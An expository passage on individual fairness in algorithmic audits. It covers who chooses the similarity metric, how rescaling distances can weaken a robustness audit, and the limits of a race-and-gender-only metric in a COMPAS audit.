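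Fleisher concludes that individual fairness should be one tool among several for reducing bias, which is compatible with using it in audits. Once an employer has stated which differences should not matter, an auditor can check the model against that statement without defining fairness. This is useful because a neural network can break a rule that everyone involved accepts. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that fairness notions should rest on comparisons and that any failure should leave finite evidence. A pair of comparable applicants with different scores is such evidence, but only for someone who accepts the metric that makes them comparable.

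Whoever chooses the metric can also influence the audit's result. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that individual fairness becomes a very weak requirement for some choices of features and metric. The effect of a tolerance depends on the metric's scale, so a developer who multiplied every distance by 10 would weaken a distributionally robust audit as much as by cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the published tolerance stayed the same. Rescaling cannot hide discrimination by name if the metric ignores names.

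The lack of a common scale causes the most trouble for metrics with many features. To measure how far apart two applicants are, the metric's designer has to decide how many years of experience are worth one good reference, and there may be no correct answer. Xue and colleagues avoided such trade-offs in their COMPAS audit by allowing only changes of race and gender. Their metric rests on one moral claim that most people would accept, that race and gender should not matter. But it cannot detect discrimination through postcodes or employment history, and adding those features means deciding how much each should count.
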